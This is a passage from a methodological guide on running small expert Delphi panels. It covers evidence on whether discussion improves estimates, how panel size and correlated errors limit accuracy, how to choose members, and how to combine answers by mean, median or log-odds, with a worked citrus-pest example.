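Individuals also improved more consistently than groups. On 12 of the 13 questions, more people got closer to the truth than got further from it, but the same was true of groups on only eight. The identity above predicts some difference of this kind. But the typical participant left ten of 13 best guesses unchanged, so wholesale conformity doesn't seem to be the explanation. Hemming and colleagues thought people were clinging to their first answers.

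The ranges improved, which matters more to a modeller. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. This gain is modest, about one more question out of 13, but it is a real improvement because the ranges did not get any wider.

Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that none of the groups answered twice without feedback, so the gains may come partly from reconsidering the questions. A small panel can run this control during training. With 12 practice questions, the facilitator picks six at random for discussion, and the panellists answer the other six again without feedback or discussion. One panel's results would be too noisy to be conclusive, but an organisation that did this at every elicitation would know within a few years whether its discussions were worth the time.

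### Forecasting for the intelligence agencies

The US forecasting tournament that shaped IDEA gave five university teams hundreds of questions on political, economic and military events over four years. One team ran seven Delphi-style groups, four in Australia and three in the United States. *The Intelligence Game* (2012), by Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, describes the groups' first year. Each group had six to ten members. Anyone with an interest in world affairs could join, and 85% of the members had degrees.

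A typical question was whether the Taliban would begin official talks with the American or Afghan government by 1 April 2012. The groups followed the IDEA steps and held their discussion by email. Members knew or could find out who the others were, so the groups were less anonymous than a classic Delphi panel.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no event it comes to

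2 × (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

The American groups' scores were 10% better than the baseline, a plain average of forecasts from other analysts. The Australian groups beat it by 51%, but they answered different questions, which the organisers had matched to the originals for structure and timing. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the Australian groups did well because their members were more varied, but had not yet tested this. The Australian groups may also have done well because their questions were easier. Both figures compare the groups with other people, so they don't isolate the effect of discussion.

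Comparing first and second forecasts within the groups is a closer test of the effect of discussion. Among participants who revised their forecasts, the second ones scored 23% better than the first. Wintle and colleagues compare this with a gain of about 4 percentage points in earlier research from averaging two estimates by the same person, without contact with others. The comparison favours discussion but probably overstates its benefit. It leaves out participants who didn't revise their forecasts, and including them reduces the group's average gain. The second forecasts were also made later, so some of the improvement may have come from newspaper reports published in the meantime.

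In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues examined data from all four years, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Most people who changed their estimates moved them towards the eventual outcome. From the second year on, a website recorded what each person did during the discussion. Among those who had answered at least 20 questions, people who wrote more comments and posted and read more background material had better Brier scores. This fits the idea that discussion helps, but diligent people probably both read more and forecast better, and would have done so without the discussion.

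Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. The change had little to do with how active they had been, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that merely seeing the others' ranges made people more confident. The researchers found no reliable link between a participant's confidence and accuracy, so narrower ranges were not a sign of better forecasts. After the second round, a panel may therefore have slightly better best guesses but much more confidence in them than is justified.

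The same study tested whether giving more weight to people with a good record improves accuracy. The organisers put the previous year's best forecasters into a separate group without telling them. This group beat the ordinary groups, and weighting its members by their performance improved its accuracy slightly more, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hanea and colleagues see support for performance weights in these results and in a larger review, where weighted combinations beat equally weighted ones in 54 of 73 expert elicitations. Four colleagues who meet once for a mini-Delphi have no record on which to base weights unless the facilitator scores them on practice questions.

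### What makes a panellist revise

A British experiment on elicitation for health care studied how people revise their estimates. *Supplementary material 2*, the experiment's published design, describes a computer game built to control everything that participants knew about the quantity they had to estimate. In the game, a student runs a clinic, treats between six and 13 patients a day with one of two invented pills, and sees how many recover. The student then gives a probability distribution for the share of all patients that the better pill would cure. Because the game is the only source of evidence, the researchers could calculate what each student ought to believe and compare the student's answer with it.

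The 72 participants, most of them studying medicine, nursing or midwifery, then saw a summary of what six other people had supposedly answered. The researchers had made it up. One version almost agreed with the student. Another had a clearly different middle value but was equally uncertain, and a third had the different middle value and half the spread. *Supplementary material 3* gives the results:

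| Summary that the student saw | Students | Revised | Average shift among those who revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the student | 25 | 5 (20%) | 1 point |
| Disagreed, equally uncertain | 24 | 13 (54%) | 4.1 points |
| Disagreed, more certain | 23 | 14 (61%) | 5.5 points |

Disagreement clearly prompted students to reconsider. They were only seven percentage points more likely to revise when the group was confident, a difference too small to mean much with groups of this size. But the group's confidence seems to have influenced how confident students were in their revised estimates. Those who revised after seeing the more certain summary narrowed their distributions by about a fifth on average, while those who revised after seeing the equally uncertain one widened theirs slightly.

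In a second test, students saw answers from three invented individuals instead of a group summary. When the three agreed, 18 of 34 students revised their own answers. When the three disagreed, nine of 38 did, although the average was the same and each of the three sounded more certain. Students apparently treated agreement among strangers as evidence. That is reasonable if the strangers worked independently, but colleagues who have read the same report will also agree, and their agreement deserves much less weight.

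Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers depends on less accurate people being more likely to revise their estimates. In the clinic game, the researchers found no sign of this, although less certain students were more likely to revise. If the same holds for experts, a second round gives more influence to confident people, whether or not they are right. With 72 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy.

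The method of asking also affected how many students revised their estimates. Some students described their distribution by placing chips in a row of bins, and others by giving its median and quartiles. In the first test, 20 of 35 chip users revised, compared with 12 of 37 of the others. When few people revise, a facilitator may therefore mistake an effect of the method for firm conviction.

This experiment is not evidence that feedback improves accuracy, because the researchers always placed the invented summary on the side of the student's answer where the right answer lay. Students who moved toward it therefore usually improved by design. A real group's median may be on the wrong side. The students also received only numbers, without reasons, so they could judge the summary only by how many people disagreed with them and how sure those people seemed.

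### The case that Delphi mostly produces conformity

The judgement researcher Fergus Bolger and his colleagues have asked whether Delphi makes groups more accurate or merely brings them into agreement. Hanea and colleagues cite their work among the critical studies in which answers converge over the rounds without necessarily getting closer to the truth. Wintle and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and others, which found that even slight social influence can undermine the advantage of averaging many opinions. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If people adjust to each other, their errors become more alike and cancel less.

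The critics think panellists can be too stubborn as well as too easily led. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, draw on research into egocentric discounting, the tendency to give other people's opinions too little weight compared with one's own. The reef participants, who left most of their answers unchanged, seem to fit that description. The same panellist can also show both faults, ignoring a good argument on one question and drifting towards a bare median on the next. Bolger and Wright propose feeding back fuller reasoning, so that panellists can respond to arguments rather than just to how many people agree. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) later used the term "virtuous opinion change" for change for the better, which is what a facilitator should want.

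According to Collins's *Improving deliberation*, a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups beat statistical groups, whose members never interact, in 12 of 14 studies. This is the right comparison for judging whether interaction helps, and the count is impressive, but it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

Users of IDEA reply instead that their protocol removes the pressure to agree. Hanea and colleagues report that the statistical dependence between participants' answers in the tournament was effectively the same before and after discussion. If discussion had made participants' errors more alike, the dependence should have risen. This is the most direct evidence against the charge of conformity, at least for discussions by email and on a website among people with little reason to defer to each other.

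Discussion can improve accuracy even when it aims at a consensus. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which a live audience split into groups of five. The researchers could analyse 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual answers. This is hard to reconcile with Dalkey's face-to-face results and with the view that discussion only spreads errors.

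Other comparisons find very little difference. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) recruited 227 people, formed 11 groups for each of the four methods, and asked the groups ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. Two recent comparisons used language models instead of people. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), deliberating groups did better than pooled individual ratings. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found a small gain in one setting and none among identical models.

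Much of this conflict would make sense if the benefit depended on whether panellists know different things. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose a task in which participants knew much the same things, and Dalkey's students presumably had similar general knowledge, so people in both studies had little to tell each other. The reef and tournament participants had read different sources and sometimes understood the question differently, and they did gain from a second round. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied how much the participants' knowledge overlapped. It does suggest that a facilitator with little time should discuss the questions where panellists cite different evidence, and skip those where all five rely on the same report.

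### From students and almanacs to experts and rare events

Dalkey chose almanac questions because the students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed estimate, and because the answers were numbers he could check. He argued that estimating under these conditions resembles what experts do when they go beyond their data, and thought results from short-term forecasting supported him. Students and almanac questions are also adequate for comparing procedures. If researchers randomly assign people to two methods and one group does better, the method is the likely cause, whoever the people are.

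The comparison is less helpful for predicting how accurate an expert panel will be. *Supplementary material 2* for the clinic game lists several differences between almanac questions and the questions experts answer for health-care models. An almanac question has a known answer, which people often reach by analogy from other facts. A health-care model usually needs an unknown parameter, such as the share of patients whose wounds heal within six months on a new treatment, and experts must estimate it from a limited and possibly biased sample of patients. With an almanac question, researchers also can't tell whether a person believed something false or expressed a sensible belief badly. The clinic game removes that ambiguity, but its students had no published studies to weigh and no colleagues with rival theories.

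Students also have less at stake in front of each other than a senior inspector does in front of subordinates, or a company scientist does when the employer would welcome a particular figure. Hanea and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their results hold where group members seek status or guard information, as they do on many expert panels.

Estimates of rare events are also hard to check because scoring them takes so many cases. Suppose that a panel gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and that none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of seeing no events was 37%. If the correct figure was 3%, it was still about 5%. So even 100 resolved questions leave some doubt about whether the estimate is three times too low. If a model multiplies that estimate by other probabilities, its output will be too low by the same factor. The Brier score hardly helps, because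 when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0018, a difference too small to detect among the ordinary errors on other questions.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared Delphi, interacting groups and structured analogies on events such as conflicts and epidemics, where forecasters have little history to work from. Structured analogies, in which forecasters reason from similar past cases, were 8.4% more accurate on average than unaided judgement. A panel could collect such cases during its discussion, so that members could exchange more than their estimates.

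The experiments are therefore much more relevant to some of the pest model's inputs than to others. The share of infested citrus shipments is a quantity that inspectors could measure next year, much like the reef's starfish, and a second round will probably improve that estimate a little. The estimated chance that the pest establishes itself within ten years can be checked against one outcome at most, and none of these studies has tested whether discussion makes a panel's estimates more accurate for that kind of event.

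## How many people to put on the panel, and how far a second panel would agree

Most of a panel's advantage over a single expert comes from averaging, so adding people improves the panel at first. The more often the panellists make the same mistakes, the sooner adding people stops helping.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A panellist's error is the difference between their estimate and the truth. Suppose that, over many questions, each panellist's errors average zero and have the same variance, s², which is then the average squared error, and that the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of r. An r of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to anyone else's, and an r of 1 means that everyone makes the same error on each question.

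To find the variance of the average of n estimates, add up the n variances of s² and the n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n². The result simplifies to

s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The table shows how much of one person's variance remains:

| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
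| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

Averaging reduces individual errors, such as those from a slip, a hunch or one person's unusual experience, but not errors that panellists share because they read the same report, trained in the same school or misread the question in the same way. If the correlation r between panellists' errors is 0.3, a panel of a thousand still has 30% of one person's variance. The typical size of an error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it shrinks less. Five people reduce it to 66% of one person's, ten to 61%, and an unlimited panel to 55%.

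Finding people who make different mistakes helps more than finding more people. Suppose a panel has five inspectors from one office whose errors correlate at 0.6. Adding five of their colleagues lowers the variance of the panel's average from 68% to 64% of a single inspector's variance. Keeping the panel at five but choosing people whose errors correlate at 0.3 lowers it to 44%. The new members may know less about the subject than the inspectors do, but even if their individual variance were 50% higher, the mixed panel's average would still have a slightly lower variance than that of the original five.

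Nobody knows r in advance, but practice questions with known answers give a rough idea. Take the squared error of the panel's mean and the average squared error of its members, average both over the questions, and divide the first figure by the second. If the result is q, then

r = (q − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If five panellists have an average squared error of 100 and the mean of their answers has an average squared error of 58, q is 0.58 and r is (0.58 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.48. If the questions use different units, the errors first need to be converted to a common scale, such as percentage error. A dozen questions are too few to estimate r precisely, but they may be enough to show that five people are in effect giving one opinion.

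### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Dalkey used the answers from his 1968 student experiments to plot error against group size. He built artificial groups by picking answers at random, took each group's median, and measured its error as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the median to the true answer, ignoring the sign. An estimate of twice or half the truth has an error of 0.69. The average error fell a good deal as the groups grew, and it was still falling at 29, the largest size he used.

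The members of these artificial groups never exchanged feedback, so the curve describes averaging alone. The curve also depends on random selection, and Dalkey doubted that anyone ever picks a small advisory panel at random. It is still falling at 29 people, which is consistent with the formula, since each extra person removes a little more variance. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 11 people to 29 would reduce the remaining variance from 36% to 32%.

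Experiments with real Delphi groups have produced less orderly results. *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* describes a 1973 experiment at the University of Kiel in which Brockhoff randomly assigned 32 employees of local banks to groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11. They sat at computer displays and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's median, and anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers could send the others a reason.

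Half the questions asked for facts about six months old, such as a past share price, and half asked for forecasts of similar figures up to six months ahead. Each group answered ten of each type, except the group of 11, which got through only eight. Brockhoff measured errors as a percentage of the correct answer and combined them with a geometric mean, which keeps one huge miss from swamping the rest:

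| Questions | Group size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 23% | 27% |
| Facts | 7 | 13% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Facts | 9 | 22% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 16% |
| Facts | 11 | 24% | 29% | 23% | 28% | 22% |
| Forecasts | 5 | 28% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Forecasts | 7 | 44% | 42% | 43% | 36% | 36% |
| Forecasts | 9 | 25% | 20% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
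| Forecasts | 11 | 12% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The group of seven was the best at facts and the worst at forecasts, and the group of 11 was the reverse. Brockhoff concluded that larger groups did not generally do better. However, he had only one group of each size, so a single well-informed banker could account for a whole row of the table. The computer also gave each group different questions, chosen at random from a common stock, so some groups may have had an easier set. The differences between groups were statistically significant, but the test treated the five rounds as separate evidence even though the same people answered the same questions in each. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from size, but it does show that any benefit is small enough for the choice of people and questions to hide it.

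In six of the eight rows, the error reached its lowest value by the third round. The group of five then got noticeably worse on both types of question. The differences between rounds could be chance, but they give an organiser no reason to run a fourth round.

Members of the small groups also told each other very little. Across all questions and rounds, the group of five sent 22 comments and the group of nine sent 113. In a group of five, only two people usually fall outside the middle half, and these two used about one in seven of their opportunities to comment. Brockhoff recommended giving small Delphi groups more chances to exchange information, which a mini-Delphi does by asking everybody for reasons.

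In large meetings, by contrast, some people contribute nothing. Brockhoff later had the bankers discuss questions face to face, in groups of 4, 7, 8 and 10. In the group of ten, two people expressed no opinion all session and a third rarely spoke, so the group effectively had about seven members. Members of the two smaller groups insisted that everyone take part. Private estimates before and after the discussion would have recorded what the silent bankers thought, but not the evidence they kept to themselves.

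In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues also averaged the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds and scored the result as a single group's. This larger panel scored 0.030 in the first round, barely better than the typical small group's 0.031, and 0.029 in the second, slightly worse than the small groups' 0.027. Its ranges contained the truth on 69% of questions in both rounds, whereas the small groups improved.

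The first-round comparison is cleaner, because by the second round the 58 participants had taken part in eight separate discussions. It also fits the formula quite well. The typical participant scored 0.042, so a group of about seven had 74% of one person's error, or 55% of the squared error. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.47. At that correlation, 58 people should score about 0.029. The calculation is crude, since the reef score is not a squared error and there were only 13 questions. Still, if marine scientists' errors correlate at nearly 0.5, going from seven people to 58 would improve accuracy only slightly.

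### Whether a different panel would give the same answer

Adding people also makes the result easier to repeat. Dalkey drew pairs of artificial groups at random and correlated their medians over 20 questions. The average correlation rose steadily with group size, and almost linearly between three and 11 members.

Repeatability keeps improving after accuracy has stopped, however. If two panels of n people come from the same pool, the variance of the difference between their averages is

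2s² × (1 − r) / n

The shared error cancels out of the difference between the panels because both make it. With r at 0.3, doubling each panel from five to ten halves the variance of their disagreement but reduces each panel's own error variance by only a sixth. Two panels of a thousand experts each would agree almost perfectly and could both be badly wrong. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if one panel says 8% and another says 20% about the same quantity, at least one of them must be off by at least six points.

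Running a second panel is expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate one from the first panel's answers. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) did this in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, using data from 23 American experts who had rated the importance of 54 items for patient safety from 1 to 4. They used the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 23 ratings at random from the original 23, allowing repeats, calculates their mean, and starts again. After 1,000 and 2,000 repetitions, the average ratings were almost the same as the panel's own. They concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

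This conclusion doesn't follow, because the bootstrap treats the 23 experts as if they were the whole population. The average of the resampled means will always be close to the original mean, whether the panel is good or bad. If we repeatedly draw five answers at random from the citrus panel's second round, the average over many draws will be about 10.4%, whether or not the true share is near that. If all five experts had said 10% after reading the same report, every draw would give exactly 10%, and the panel would look perfectly stable.

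The bootstrap does give one useful figure, the standard deviation of the resampled means. For the first patient-safety item, this was 0.12, compared with 0.57 for the experts' ratings. The textbook formula for the standard error, 0.57 / √23, gives the same 0.12 without resampling. This figure estimates how far the mean would typically move if somebody drew another 23 people at random from a similar population. Akins and colleagues recruited their panel by telephone, letter and referral from about 100 qualified people, so we can't tell from their data how the rest would have answered.

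Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, criticise the earlier study for starting from a small group of similar people. They took three international surveys with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants, drew smaller groups from each, and counted how often a group's median rating of an item equalled the full survey's median. Groups of 20 matched on 68% of items on average, groups of 40 on 76% and groups of 60 on 81%. Going from 80 people to 160 added only three percentage points.

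This is a better design, because the small groups leave out most of the people in the full survey. But participants rated the importance of items for guidelines and similar lists, mostly on a nine-point scale, and a median that differed by one point counted as a failure just as much as one that differed by five. An analyst who needs a probability would rather know how large the difference is. Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants, or 20 to 30 for each type of stakeholder. That is sensible for a guideline that has to represent patients, doctors and researchers, but it doesn't mean a panel of six estimates infestation rates badly.

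Advice on panel size for one kind of Delphi is often applied to the other without this distinction. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends 8 to 23 participants and cites Akins and colleagues in support of 23, though it calls their work a single dated study. That upper limit is just the number of people on one panel. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide for critical-care researchers, suggests 10 to 15 people with similar backgrounds or up to 20 with mixed ones. It also cites a review in which panels ranged from three members to more than 400, with a median of 17. These figures describe what researchers usually do and are not evidence that panels of these sizes work well.

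### Two panels on the same earthquakes

Nuclear engineers had a real second panel to compare with the first. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity industry, each asked experts about earthquake risk at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are rare there, so the experts had little data and interpreted it differently. For each site, the analysts calculated a hazard curve from each set of expert judgements. A hazard curve shows the yearly probability that the ground will shake harder than a given level. The analysts reported both the mean and the median of these curves.

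For most sites, the two studies' mean curves differed significantly, while the medians were much closer. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues recall in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the gap caused considerable consternation and that nobody could fully explain it at the time. According to a National Academies review, the sponsors at first asked Budnitz's seven-member committee mainly to reconcile the two studies.

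A US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1992), shows how much one expert affected the gap between the Livermore and EPRI studies. It compares their median curves for the yearly probability of shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At the typical nuclear site, Livermore's probability was 1.67 times EPRI's, but only 1.06 times without Livermore's ground-motion expert number 5. The average ratio was higher because some sites had much larger gaps. It was 2.78 with this expert and 1.69 without.

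One extreme answer shifts a mean even more when probabilities are small. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The mean is about 1 in 480, and the fifth expert's answer accounts for 96% of it. A second panel without such a member would have a mean of 1 in 10,000, about a twentieth as much. Both medians would be 1 in 10,000. The median is therefore more repeatable, and DOE describes median hazard estimates as apparently stable. But the median could still be wrong, because the fifth expert may be the only one who has noticed a real danger.

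The earthquake studies don't isolate the effect of changing the experts. According to DOE, some experts took part in both, which should have made the results more alike. The procedures also differed. Livermore's study used more models of how shaking weakens with distance, covering a wider range of opinion, and the two teams elicited uncertainty in different ways. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the disagreements between such studies come more from procedure than from geology. An organiser who wants to know whether another panel would agree should therefore keep the questions, evidence file, number of rounds and averaging rule the same, since a change in any of them could also explain a difference in results.

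Officials still needed figures. In 1992 the department's reviewers advised against basing its safety standards on either study's mean curve. DOE (1995) later allowed its sites to average EPRI's mean curves with newer ones from Livermore.

In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz and colleagues (1998) would allow the facilitator to give an expert less weight only if the expert's answer is far from the others and the expert can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. They describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this opinion a fifth of the total. If the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would share it, the facilitator could give it a weight of one in a hundred.

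Their argument relies on treating the panel as a sample of the scientific community, whose overall view the study should represent. This is a reasonable aim for a regulator, who must defend a decision to many experts. A modeller who wants the most accurate estimate may object that the number of people who hold an opinion is weak evidence for it, especially if they all learned it from the same textbook. Reweighting also gives the facilitator a lot of power over the result, so it should be done, if at all, before anyone has calculated its effect.

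### The same people later, and agreement inside one panel

A panellist who says 30% in March may say 40% in June without having learned anything new. In the forecasting research mentioned earlier, averaging two estimates by the same person improved accuracy, which could only happen if the two estimates differed. Few studies have properly tested how much Delphi panellists' probabilities drift, partly because people remember their earlier answers, and partly because new evidence arrives if researchers wait long enough for them to forget.

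Livermore's follow-up is a partial example. DOE reports that the seismicity experts revised their inputs and that the mean hazard for the Savannah River nuclear site came out significantly lower than in the original study. But Livermore had also reduced the range of uncertainty about ground motion, and the experts presumably knew that people had questioned the first results. Because the follow-up was a deliberate correction, it doesn't show how far the answers would have moved in an ordinary repeat.

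It takes little extra work to measure how much a small panel's answers drift. The facilitator repeats three or four of the original questions in a later session without showing anyone their earlier answers. If individual answers change by five points on average with no new evidence, the analyst shouldn't give much weight to a two-point difference between inputs.

Agreement within one panel is much easier to measure than agreement between two, but it is a poor substitute. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated Delphi surveys in which experts gave random ratings from 1 to 10, then moved towards the nearest cluster of opinion. Changing the panel size from 6 to 50 shifted the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, by as much as 3.6 points, and changing how readily the experts conformed shifted the share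 of pairs in agreement by up to 48 percentage points. Because the initial ratings were random, all the agreement came from chance and conformity. An analyst therefore can't conclude that one subject is better understood than another by comparing the interquartile range of a panel of six with that of a panel of 30.

A panel's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. The pest panel put the chance of arrival at 0.5 and the chance of getting past inspection after arrival at 0.4, so the chance that both happen should be 0.2. If the facilitator later asks for that combined chance and the panel says 0.35, at least one of the three figures is wrong. The facilitator needs to check each panellist's answers separately, because the medians can be inconsistent even when every panellist is consistent. Suppose three people give the two steps as 0.2 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.2.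 The median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two medians gives 0.25. But the three people's products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18, with a median of 0.18.

### Choosing the members

Organisers usually look for the people who know the most, and the simplest way to find them is to ask people how much they know. In the reef study, participants rated their knowledge of five subjects from 0 to 10. Those who rated themselves higher were hardly more accurate, with correlations between self-rating and error of −0.01 to −0.17, none statistically significant. Years of experience predicted accuracy no better. Some subjects had only one question, though, so luck had a large effect on the scores and could have hidden a moderate link. All the participants also knew enough to volunteer, so the finding is a reason not to rank qualified people by self-rated knowledge, but it doesn't show that people without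 expertise would do as well as marine biologists.

Colleagues' recommendations were no more reliable. The 13 participants named as experts did about as well as the six named as novices with possible insight, although six people are too few for a firm comparison. The most accurate and best calibrated participants had no recommendation. Colleagues named 85 men and 37 women as experts, which may simply reflect who works in the field. But men's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women, who gave somewhat wider ranges. An organiser who relies on reputation may therefore choose a more overconfident panel.

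Brockhoff's bankers rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and the people with the highest ratings were often not the most accurate. The ratings mostly followed how long someone had worked in banking. The people who did best on factual questions weren't reliably the best forecasters either. Within the four groups, the rank correlations between factual and forecasting performance were −0.30, −0.39, 0.36 and −0.15. These figures are very uncertain because each group had so few people, but they are a reason to be wary of choosing forecasters with a quiz.

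When Dalkey combined the self-ratings of a whole group, he found that group answers tended to be more accurate on questions where the students rated themselves as more competent. This doesn't contradict the reef study, because people may know that they understand water temperature better than starfish without knowing whether they understand starfish better than the person next to them. Brockhoff found a similar relationship in only two of his four Delphi groups, and only for forecasts. He pointed out that students in the RAND work on self-ratings could compare all the questions before rating themselves, while his bankers saw one at a time. A facilitator can still use low ratings across the panel as a sign that a question needs more evidence or another member.

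Hemming and colleagues accept anyone who knows enough to understand the questions. For a panel of five, that leaves too many candidates, so the organiser also needs to consider what each person would add. The organiser can list the relevant kinds of evidence and find someone who knows each kind first-hand. For the citrus question, these could be growers' spraying records, inspections at the ports, the pest's biology, related pests, and outbreaks in exporting countries. Two inspectors from the same port would know the same records and probably have the same blind spots.

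Akins and colleagues give nearly opposite advice because they think similar training makes a small panel dependable. Similar people probably produce more repeatable answers, but they are also more likely to share errors, which a second panel of the same kind would repeat.

Budnitz and colleagues raise a harder objection to variety, because they want all the experts to study the same data and models before giving their estimates. They think equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally well informed and either independent or about equally dependent on each other. Sharing evidence makes the experts' errors more alike, but it can also make them smaller, and the panel gains if the second effect is larger. A mini-Delphi is a fair compromise, because its panellists share evidence only after giving their first estimates.

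The committee also asks experts to evaluate the whole range of defensible views, not only to advocate their own. If the leading specialist on a question has spent 20 years defending one answer, that person may be more useful as a witness who presents the case for that answer to the panel than as one of its five members.

### Leaving one person out, and settling on a size

An analyst can find out in a few minutes how much a result depends on each panellist by removing one person at a time and recalculating. The citrus panel's second-round answers were 3, 6, 8, 10 and 25%. The last column below uses the mean to calculate how many infested shipments get past inspectors, given 400 shipments a year and a miss rate of 0.4:

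| Left out | Median | Mean | Missed shipments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8% | 10.4% | 16.6 |
| Ash | 9% | 12.3% | 19.6 |
| Birch | 9% | 11.5% | 18.4 |
| Cedar | 8% | 11% | 17.6 |
| Elm | 7% | 10.5% | 16.8 |
| Oak | 7% | 6.8% | 10.8 |

Suppose the agency will hire another inspector if it expects more than 15 missed shipments. If it uses the mean, it hires one when any panelist except Oak is absent. If it uses the median, the estimate stays between 11.2 and 14.4 whoever is absent, so it never hires one. The agency should know before it acts that its decision depends on Oak's answer and on the choice between mean and median.

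Oak's influence is not a reason to remove Oak, who brought evidence of an outbreak and so is not the unsupported outlier that Budnitz and colleagues had in mind. The agency should check how much of the citrus trade comes from the outbreak region and look for a second person who knows about the outbreak. If that person independently estimates 20%, the high estimate no longer rests on one individual.

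The check understates Oak's influence, too, because Ash and Birch both raised their answers by a point after the discussion, and removing Oak's number does not undo those changes. If the other four had met without Oak and kept their first answers, their mean would have been 6.3%. The check also cannot detect an error that all five people share, since the error remains whichever person is removed.

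Five to ten completed sets of answers is a defensible size for a panel that estimates probabilities. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the best size at 5 to 12, and they advise recruiting 10 to 12 people because some will drop out. At the reef study's drop-out rate, an organiser who wants six people to finish would need to start with eight. Recruiting strangers takes many more invitations. The reef team emailed 305 people to get 76 first-round responses.

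Three or four people can still be better than one, and sometimes nobody else is available. The main problem is that each person's answer counts for a third or a quarter of the mean. A report based on such a panel should print every individual answer and the leave-one-out results, and present the estimate as the judgement of those people, not of the field.

A panel of more than ten makes most sense when the extra people bring different evidence. If errors correlate at only 0.1, doubling the panel from five to ten lowers the remaining variance from 28% to 19%, a much larger reduction than at 0.6. A larger panel may also be necessary when several professions or interest groups have to accept the result.

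An organiser who has ten willing people could also run two panels of five, with the same questions and evidence but separate discussions. The organiser can still average all ten answers at the end, and the panels can exchange reasons once both have finished, but the facilitator has to run a second session. If one panel arrives at 8% and the other at 20%, the agency has found a disagreement that a single panel of ten might have hidden by reporting 14%.

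## Combining the panel's answers into one distribution

The citrus panel's second answers were 3, 6, 8, 10 and 25%, but the agency's model takes a single value for the share of infested shipments. As the leave-one-out check showed, the mean and the median of these answers lead to opposite decisions about hiring an inspector. The analyst's choice of how to combine the answers therefore partly determines the model's input.

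### Mean, median and log-odds

A third common rule is to average on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each panellist's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the average back into a probability. The citrus panel's five log-odds are −3.48, −2.75, −2.44, −2.20 and −1.10. Their average is −2.39, which converts to 8.4%.

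The table compares the three rules on the citrus answers, on the same answers with Ash's 3% changed to 0.03%, and on the earlier earthquake example, where four experts said 1 in 10,000 and a fifth said 1 in 100:

| Rule | Citrus panel | Ash says 0.03% | Earthquake panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.4% | 9.8% | 1 in 480 |
| Median | 8% | 8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Log-odds average | 8.4% | 3.5% | 1 in 4,000 |

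The mean is the right rule if the analyst believes one panellist is correct but has no idea which. It also suits decisions about expected losses, because the expected number of missed shipments is proportional to the expected share.

The median protects against slips and misreadings, since it would stay at 8% even if Oak said 90%. But it would also stay at 8% if Oak said 90% because of something the others didn't know. A good discussion clears up most misreadings, so an answer that is still far from the others afterwards deserves more weight than it gets in the median.

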